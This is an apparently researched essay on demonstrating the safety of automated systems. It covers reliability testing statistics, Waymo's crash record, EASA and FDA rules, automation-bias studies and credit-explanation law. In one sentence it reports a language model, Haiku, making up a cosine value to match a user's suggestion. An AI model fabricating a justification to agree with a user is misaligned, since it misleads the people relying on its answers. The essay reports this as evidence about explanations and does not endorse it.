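When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system that has run for 3,000 hours without failing could still have a failure rate of one in 1,000 hours.

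Aviation guidance commonly sets a limit of about one catastrophic failure of an aircraft system per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, and any significant change to the software would restart the count.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND research institute applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because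 the estimate requires data on nearly 100 deaths.

### Why redundancy and past success do not solve the problem

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that no statistical method could establish that software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. As a shortcut, they considered running two separately written programs and relying on them not to fail together. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both would fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours.

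It is hard to show that the failures are independent. At one failure per 100,000 hours, joint failures stay below one in a billion hours only if at most one failure in 10,000 affects both programs. By the rule of three, engineers would have to observe 30,000 failures without a joint one to show this. That would take 3 billion hours, so the shortcut saves no testing time. The failures may also not be independent. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

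Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a failure-free record says about the future. Suppose an assessor starts with no reason to favour one failure rate over another. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *x* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *x*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of running for a billion. Littlewood and Strigini concluded only that testing could not show such systems to be safe enough, not that they are unsafe.

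### Prior evidence and safety cases

Engineers already know how they designed the system, what they have proved about it, and how similar systems have performed. A safety case organises this evidence into an argument in which specific tests, proofs or analyses support each safety claim. For ACAS X, the safety case could combine simulations, flight tests, sensor checks and proofs about the system's advice.

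An example with made-up numbers shows how much this helps. Suppose the design evidence makes assessors 90% sure that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, and they think that otherwise it fails once in 100,000 hours. If it then runs for 500,000 hours without failing, their confidence rises to 99.9%, because the worse system would almost certainly have failed by then. But if the alternative is one failure in 10 million hours, the same test raises their confidence only from 90% to 90.4%, because even the worse system would very likely pass. Nearly all their confidence then comes from the design evidence.

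Prior evidence can justify more confidence than a test alone, but only to the extent that the evidence is sound. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support failure rates as low as one in a billion. Assessors also have less experience of how development practices affect the failure rates of learned systems.

Designers can also require less reliability from each part. A collision avoidance system is a backup that matters only after air traffic control and the pilots have failed to keep aircraft apart. If that happened once in 10 million flight hours, a risk ratio of 0.005 would reduce near collisions to one in 2 billion hours. The system would need to work 99.5% of the time, which is feasible to test. This reasoning assumes that the backup doesn't fail for the same reasons as air traffic control and the pilots, so a milder form of Butler and Finelli's problem remains.

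### Waymo's road record

Road crashes are common enough to study statistically. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
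| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With only 3 events, the true reduction could be as small as 85%, even if the benchmark is exactly right. The reductions have also persisted as the mileage has grown. An earlier Waymo study, covering 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and the latest figure is 93%.

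Waymo recorded no crashes with serious injuries in three of its cities, so the rule of three applies directly.

| City | Miles (millions) | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's record in Los Angeles is good evidence that it is involved in fewer serious crashes than human drivers would be, but in Atlanta, a record of no such crashes over 8.6 million miles is still consistent with a rate higher than the human one.

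Waymo's total mileage has nearly reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths, and Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. The evidence on deaths alone is therefore much weaker than the evidence on injuries.

### Objections to the human baseline

Human drivers don't report every crash, while Waymo has to report even minor contact. Waymo therefore assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes and raises the human benchmark accordingly. The 32% is a national estimate and may not fit each city. Without the correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the benchmark. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

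Location matters more. The injury benchmark is 6.71 crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's own rates are 0.67 and 0.86. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the benchmarks differ. Waymo adjusts the benchmarks for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, so the result partly depends on how well that adjustment works.

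The benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The record provides little evidence about rural roads or cities with heavy snow. The human average includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, so it is a lower standard than a careful driver's record. The miles span several years of software updates, so they don't measure the current version alone.

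The gap in injury crashes in these cities is too large for these objections to account for. But most of this evidence accumulated while passengers were already riding in the cars. Waymo describes the figures as retrospective validation and says it uses a separate safety case to decide whether its software is ready for the road.

### Europe's proposed rules for learned systems in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for aviation systems that learn from data. It published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act.

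The proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Networks that steered an unmanned aircraft without a person involved would probably fall outside both levels. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the required evidence would depend on how much authority a system has and how much its failure would affect safety.

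Ordinary aviation software standards rely heavily on tracing each piece of code back to a written requirement. This doesn't work for a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. EASA's guidance therefore introduces "learning assurance", which extends the checks to the training data and the learning process. In a 2026 paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions its developers designed it for. The evidence includes controls on how developers select and label data, robustness tests, and monitoring in use.

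The ACAS Xu networks would have an unusual advantage under such rules because their training data come from a table that gives the intended advice for each situation. Engineers can compare a network's output with that advice in any situation they choose. Developers of a system that recognises runways in camera images have no such table, and must show that their images cover a wide enough range of weather, lighting and airports.

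EASA also asks for explainability, but this is much less than a complete causal account. Its 2026 paper describes transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's purpose and limits. Neither a pilot nor an accident investigator needs to know what each of a network's 300 units does. A pilot may need to know why an alert appeared and whether the system is working outside its tested conditions, and an investigator needs recorded data to reconstruct what happened.

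EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general requirements to the existing rules for each area of aviation.

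## US rules on clinical decision support: recommendations a clinician can check

US law generally treats software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as a medical device, so the FDA can require evidence that it works before a company sells it. In 2016 Congress made an exception for software whose recommendations a clinician can check. A developer that explains its software's recommendations well enough can therefore sometimes avoid the kind of review IDx-DR went through.

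### The four criteria

The exception is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and its wording appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*. Software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind such as treatment guidelines.
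3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that nobody intends the professional to rely primarily on the software.

These criteria concern what the software is for. Congress did not define "basis" or require evidence that clinicians review it, or that they would notice a bad recommendation if they did.

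Software that meets all four criteria can go on sale without FDA review, and software that fails any of them is a device. A good explanation can help software meet only the fourth criterion, so it could not exempt IDx-DR, which analyses photographs, or an app that advises patients directly.

Congress also let the US health secretary bring exempt software back under the device rules if the secretary finds it reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. The secretary must first publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. This power is useful only after someone has discovered a problem.

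### What counts as a basis

The FDA explains how it interprets the law in guidance, which is not binding. The current version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), came out on 6 January 2026, with a minor correction on 29 January. Developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways, but the FDA recommends that they disclose the following:

| What the developer discloses | What a doctor can learn from it |
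|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | Whether the software is meant for this case |
| Inputs, how to obtain them and why they are relevant | What the software takes into account |
| The general approach, such as an expert panel, statistical modelling or machine learning | The type of method |
| The data used, including patient groups and collection sites | Whether the doctor's own patients are similar |
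| Results of validation studies | How well it performed, and for whom |
| Missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs for this patient | Reasons to doubt this recommendation |

Much of this basis is performance evidence. The study results and the description of the data help a doctor judge how far to trust the software, but they do not explain why it produced a particular recommendation. Knowing that the developer used "statistical modelling" also explains very little. A doctor who had all this information about the pneumonia model would have known that the model used asthma as an input and predicted deaths well, but not that asthma lowered the risk score.

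In one example, the FDA does ask for something closer to a causal explanation. A program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA considers the program a device partly because doctors cannot see which key variables influenced its recommendations. The developer also does not disclose the inputs adequately or describe how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity.

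A list of key variables might have exposed the asthma pattern if it showed whether each variable raised or lowered the score. A developer of an opaque system would probably produce the list by feature attribution, which may not match what the system did. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation, but it does not set a test of whether the explanation accurately reflects what the system did.

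Software that applies written rules can provide a much more complete basis for its recommendations. In another FDA example, a program matches a patient with kidney failure to the criteria in treatment guidelines. A doctor can see which criteria the patient meets, read the guidelines and repeat the reasoning by hand.

### How the wording changed after 2022

In the previous version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the FDA asked for "a summary of the logic or methods relied upon". It now asks for a summary of the "general approach", in as much detail as suits the user, and treats the logic or methods as an optional part of that summary. It also warns developers against overloading doctors with information.

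Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, say that the earlier disclosure requirements seemed virtually impossible to meet. Both are lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules, and they expect the change to please developers with complex or secret algorithms. But even the old wording required little explanation of a learned system. In 2022 the FDA listed "AI/ML techniques" as an example of a method a developer might name in its summary.

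Two of the FDA's examples show that disclosure can determine whether a program is a device. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It meets the fourth criterion because doctors get the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, and a note of which studies best match the patient. Another program ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, but it is a device because doctors don't get the full reports and aren't told which studies best match the patient. The FDA's description of the chemotherapy program does not mention any test of whether doctors who use the rankings choose better treatments.

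### Small changes that lead to regulation

The FDA also gives pairs of examples in which a small change to a program brings it under active regulation. In one pair, the first program predicts a patient's risk of cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks. Its inputs are weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone that the heart releases under strain.

| Version of the software | FDA's position |
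|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Also uses genetic variants with no established relevance | Regulates it as a device |
| Predicts an event within the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |

The 24-hour version could use the same inputs and an equally simple formula, and be just as easy for a doctor to understand. The FDA treats it differently because a doctor facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the prediction. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA does not say how long a prediction's time horizon must be to avoid review. In another example, the agency accepts predictions of death within 90 days of a lung transplant, so the limit seems to be between one day and three months, though it may vary with the decision.

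Software that analyses a patient's scans fails the first criterion, however well the developer explains it. For example, the FDA does not intend to regulate software that drafts treatment plans for cognitive impairment from a patient's diagnosis, age, sex, other illnesses and preferences, but the same software would fail the criterion if it also analysed the patient's PET scans. Software can use a radiologist's written report of a scan without failing the criterion, because a person has already interpreted the image.

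Even the first version of the cardiovascular software is not legally exempt. The FDA still holds that software giving a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the third criterion, but it has chosen not to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. It could reverse that choice without a change in the law.

In 2022 the FDA treated every risk score for a specific disease as a device. The law firm King & Spalding objected in *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that the legal test is only whether software supports or provides recommendations. The new policy gives developers most of what the firm sought.

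### Urgency and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. It can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. The FDA argues that urgency makes automation bias worse because the user has no time to consider other information. It therefore treats software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis as a device, even if the basis for the alarm is clear.

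In 2022 the FDA also argued that people are more likely to accept a single answer without question than to accept the first item on a list. It dropped that argument in 2026, when it relaxed its position on single recommendations. It also moved the discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth, which has little practical effect because software for urgent decisions already counted as a device.

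In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. Cooley also criticises the FDA for supporting its concern with a single paper, which an aeronautics institute published in 2004.

Better evidence for automation bias now exists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

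| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Real products may make fewer mistakes than this simulated one, and their mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. The experiment did not compare urgent with unhurried decisions, so it supports the FDA's general concern more than its specific claim about urgency.

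### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

The fourth criterion is a useful safeguard only if clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation often recognise a bad one. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this assumption with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

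The clinicians judged two cases without software and were 73.0% accurate. They then judged six cases with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model.

| Change in clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
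|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy they lost. The heatmaps showed the bias but did not protect clinicians from it. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, with heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant signs of age such as low bone density.

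Software that analyses X-rays is a device even if a clinician can check its recommendations, and a heatmap is only one type of explanation. Several studies since 2025 have examined written explanations, which are closer to what the exemption covers.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examines references to medical sources, a basis that the FDA particularly favours. Physicians answered questions alone and with a language model's help, producing 736 pairs of answers. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the correct answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. But when the model was wrong, a supporting citation reduced how often physicians resisted its advice, from 92% of the time to 35%.

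If the citations caused these differences, they add 43 correct answers for every 100 cases in which only the model is right and remove 57 for every 100 in which only the physician is right. They would therefore help overall only if the model were right in more than 57% of these disagreements. A physician needs performance statistics to know whether it is, because the citation does not show this. The citations may not account for the whole difference, however, because a wrong answer that comes with a supporting source may also be more plausible than other wrong answers.

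Written explanations had a similar effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). People who received them relied on AI advice more appropriately overall but were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for people without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases better with a language model's help. Biased responses from the model greatly reduced that gain, and showing the doctors more of its reasoning did not restore it. A language model can write a plausible justification for a wrong answer, as Haiku did when it made up a cosine value to match the user's suggestion.

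*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, includes one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. That combined score can improve even if clinicians accept more correct advice but get no better at rejecting incorrect advice. The review also links over-reliance to time pressure in some studies, which supports the FDA's argument about urgency slightly better than the source the FDA cites.

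*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on diagnosing skin disease in which explanations increased automation bias among members of the public, while experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice. This supports the decision to exempt only software for professionals. But the paper also cites evidence that nearly every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

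People sometimes accept recommendations they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists relied little on the software, yet their accuracy still fell by 7 percentage points when its advice was wrong and rose by only 3 when it was right.

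Clinicians also need a better answer of their own. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians working without software chose the best treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions, or 47%. The researchers picked difficult cases, but doctors are most likely to want advice on those.

### The case for the exemption

The exemption makes most sense for simple tools whose advice doctors can check against what they already know. The FDA's examples include a warning that a patient with asthma should not take certain beta-blockers, an alert about a duplicate test order, and a reminder that a patient is due for a vaccination. A doctor can verify each in a moment. Requiring a clinical study for every such tool would delay useful products and take reviewers' time, with little gain in safety.

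Doctors also know things about a patient that are not in the software's inputs, so they need to be free to disagree with it. Performance evidence can help them do so. If a developer tested a risk score only on men under 60, a doctor treating an 80-year-old woman has good reason to be cautious about the score, even without knowing how it works.

Developers who follow the guidance for exempt software give doctors a description of the validation studies and of the patients in the data. The FDA's public summaries of authorised AI devices often omit the study's design or the patients' demographics, so doctors may be told more about exempt software than the public is told about some authorised devices.

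### Explanation as a way out of testing

The main objection is that the exemption lets a developer replace independent review with disclosure. Suppose two companies sell software for the same non-urgent decision. One system is opaque, so its developer must satisfy the FDA. The other gives doctors a basis they can review, so its developer can start selling it at once without FDA review, even if it is less accurate. London argues that accuracy should usually count for more than explanation, which suggests the opposite priority.

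The guidance asks developers to describe their validation results, but no regulator checks those results before exempt software goes on sale, and a doctor cannot check them by reading them. Researchers needed thousands of patient records to find that Epic's sepsis model was less accurate at Michigan than the company's documents reported. Gonzalez and Newberger, who generally think the FDA has been too strict with low-risk software, worry that risk scores could endanger patients if developers have not validated them properly. They ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of safety, and note that it made these changes without first inviting public comment.

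Testing matters even when a doctor makes the final decision. Suppose software gives 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and doctors override 38% of the wrong ones, about the rate in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They would follow 62 wrong recommendations. If testing had led the developer to halve the error rate, and doctors who were shown no explanations overrode 40% of the wrong recommendations, they would follow 30 wrong ones.

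Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for how generative AI devices perform, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is stronger for exempt software, because no regulator has evaluated it before doctors must. The FDA plans formal guidance on generative AI, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

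The FDA could address part of this problem without reviewing every product. It already says that some developers may need usability tests to show they meet the fourth criterion. In such a test, a developer could give the intended clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations, each with its full basis, and publish the share of incorrect recommendations the clinicians rejected. With 200 independent responses to incorrect recommendations, that share would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. The test would cost much less than a trial with patients, and it would measure whether clinicians can make the check the exemption depends on.

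## Credit decisions: laws that require reasons

In the United States, a lender that turns someone down must give that person the main reasons. Developers of clinical software have no such duty, but lenders do, however accurate their models are. Congress added this requirement to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976, when lenders scored applicants with simple tables of points, if they scored them at all. Some lenders now use models in which hundreds of inputs affect the score in combination, so it can be hard to say which ones led to a denial.

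### What a US lender has to tell an applicant

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons, so a lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and publishes an official commentary on it. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of that commentary, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually scored and to include every factor that was a principal reason for the decision. It also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

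The lender must name the principal reasons for its decision, but it doesn't have to explain how or why they counted against the applicant. It can cite "length of residence" without saying how many more years would have been enough. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender therefore has to give a very short causal explanation of the system, but no explanation of the domain, such as why a car's age is related to repayment.

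In June 2022 the CFPB applied these rules to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*. The bureau held that lenders may not use a model if its complexity prevents them from giving accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. It added in a footnote that lenders had to be able to check the accuracy of post-hoc explanations, because these only approximate the model. The bureau thought such checks might be impossible for some models.

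A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), said that lenders could not tick the nearest item on the sample form's checklist of common reasons if it was not the real reason. In an example from the circular, given by the law firm BH Law PLLC, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough if a model refused someone because of their profession.

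The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau argued that guidance going beyond the law was invalid, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only where this would reduce the burden on companies. These grounds applied to the whole batch and were not specific to complex models. In August 2026, the commentary still required accurate reasons, with no exception for models that are hard to understand. A lender that can't explain its model is therefore still at risk, but it no longer faces a federal regulator that has said it won't accept this as an excuse.

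### What a European company has to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract.

A mobile operator refused a contract to a woman known in the case as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit. A court in Vienna asked an expert what else she needed, and the expert listed items including the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The agency would also give her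 other people's scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

The EU court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, so that she could contest the result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency had to explain the calculation even if it was complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

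Companies that claim a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. This requirement matters because an applicant can rarely tell whether an explanation is faithful. The account CK received was easy to understand but did not match the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a second right, to ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain its role in a decision that significantly affects them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). It also covers decisions that a person made based on the system's output, whereas the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

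It is unclear when this right starts in practice. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers to expect it on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, while the right is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*), so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the test for whether a system is high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that no system meets it yet. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly. For now, a refused applicant has a much stronger claim under the GDPR.

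### Dividing a score among its inputs

With a points table, a lender could compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average for other people. The CFPB's commentary accepts an average taken over all applicants or over those who only just passed. When inputs interact, each input no longer has its own points to compare, so lenders need some form of feature attribution. A popular kind uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game.

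Let *v*(*S*) be the average score when the inputs in a set *S* take the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the comparison group. The inputs then take on the applicant's values one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the change it makes to the average score, averaged over every order in which the *n* inputs could do this:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

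The sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out input *i*. The Shapley values of all the inputs add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the group's average score.

An invented lender uses two yes-or-no inputs and approves anyone who scores at least 600. It has 100 applicants.

| | Score | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, normal income | 700 | 80 |
| Missed payment, normal income | 600 | 10 |
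| No missed payment, low income | 640 | 0 |
| Missed payment, low income | 500 | 10 |

The average score is 670. A refused applicant with both problems scores 500, so the two inputs have to share a gap of −170.

Suppose the missed payment is counted first. If all 100 applicants had missed a payment and kept their own incomes, 90 would score 600 and 10 would score 500, for an average of 590, so the missed payment gets −80. Giving everyone a low income as well lowers the average to 500, so income gets −90.

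In the other order, giving everyone a low income puts 80 applicants at 640 and 20 at 500. The average is then 612, a change of −58 for income. Giving everyone a missed payment as well lowers the average to 500, a change of −112 for the missed payment. Averaging the two orders gives −96 for the missed payment and −74 for income, so the missed payment is the leading reason.

This calculation used 80 imaginary people with low incomes and clean records. No actual applicant was like that, because everyone in this population with a low income has also missed a payment. A different version of the method accounts for this correlation by averaging only over real applicants who share the value in question. Those with a missed payment average 550, and those with a low income average 500. If the missed payment is considered first, it gets −120 and income gets −50. If income is considered first, it gets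 the whole −170. Averaging the two orders gives −60 for the missed payment and −110 for income.

The lender could also compare the refused applicant with the ten people who only just passed. They had missed payments too, so this comparison attributes the whole gap of −100 to income and none to missed payments.

| Comparison | Missed payment | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants, inputs varied separately | −96 | −74 |
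| All applicants, correlation kept | −60 | −110 |
| Applicants who just passed | 0 | −100 |

Every row uses the same model, which the table of scores shows in full. Even a complete causal account of a system doesn't determine which reason is the principal one. This hardly matters with two inputs, because the lender can list both, but if there are 50 inputs and room for four reasons, the choice of method can determine which reasons the applicant is given.

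A lender that takes its reasons from the version that keeps the correlation could also break the commentary's rule that reasons must be factors the lender actually scored. That version would give income a share even if the lender's model ignored income, because low income is correlated with missed payments. The version that varies inputs separately never gives a share to an input the model ignores, but it relies on the model's scores for combinations of inputs that may never occur.

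### When an attribution is no better than a guess

An applicant cannot tell from an input's large negative Shapley value whether changing that input a little would help. Suppose a score depends only on how many credit cards a person has, and an applicant with three cards scores 50 below average. The Shapley value for the number of cards has to be −50, since it is the only input. It would be −50 both at a lender where a fourth card would raise the score and at one where a fourth card would lower it.

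Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that this problem is general. Their theorems apply to methods whose shares add up to the full gap from the baseline, and whose shares for the sum of two models equal the sums of the two models' shares. Shapley values have both properties, as does integrated gradients, a common method for neural networks. If the model could be any of a rich enough class, such as neural networks, someone who uses these shares to judge how the score responds to small changes can do no better than random guessing.

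Like the hardness results for finding circuits, this result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that attributions usually mislead people about ordinary credit models. But a lender can't assume that attributions are informative without checking its own model, and a direct check is often easy. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, the lender can change the income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this sort of repeated querying once someone has decided exactly what to ask.

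In 2025, Eric Günther, Balázs Szabados and colleagues defined an explanation as informative if it narrows down the set of models that could have produced it. By this definition, Shapley-based explanations are uninformative if people know only that the model is a decision tree, which could be any size. They become informative under stronger assumptions about the model's simplicity. So attributions are most dependable for models that people could have read without them, such as additive models like the one for pneumonia. If such a model's inputs are varied separately, each input's Shapley value is the height of its curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average. Anyone who collected enough of these values could redraw the curve.

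### The smallest change that would alter the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without revealing how the model works. For an applicant with inputs *x*, a model *f* and a pass mark of 600, the lender looks for

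the *x*′ that minimises *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) ≥ 600

where *d* measures how far apart two sets of inputs are. The EU court's suggestion in CK's case is close to this idea. A counterfactual also avoids the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified, since the lender has run the model on the changed inputs and knows the result.

The refused applicant in the example has two counterfactuals. The score would be 640 without the missed payment, or 600 with a normal income, and either score would have led to approval. Neither counterfactual is more correct than the other. Which change is smaller depends on *d*, and there is no natural way to weigh a missed payment against a few thousand dollars of income. A model with dozens of inputs can have a great many counterfactuals, so the lender has to choose which to disclose, and it could choose one that avoids awkward questions.

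Counterfactual explanations also differ in how useful they are. Some people can raise their income, but nobody can undo a missed payment, though its effect may fade. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that changing one input in real life often changes others. Suppose an applicant is 20 points short, and an extra $5,000 of income would add 20 points. The applicant moves to a better-paid job, but this resets the time spent with the current employer, which takes away 30 points. The score falls by 10 points overall, even though the applicant would have reached the required score if only income had changed. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera conclude that useful advice requires a causal model of how a person's circumstances affect one another.

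### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones. A separate explanation can't match an opaque model in every case, because it could then replace the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about how the model treats one applicant in ten, and nobody can tell which applicants those are from the explanation alone.

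She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate when the data are tables of meaningful quantities, such as income and payment history. Many models often fit such data about equally well, and she argues that at least one of them is likely to be simple. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition to build an opaque model of home equity loans and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model, which scored groups of related inputs and combined those scores into one. It was about as accurate as the opaque models the team had tried.

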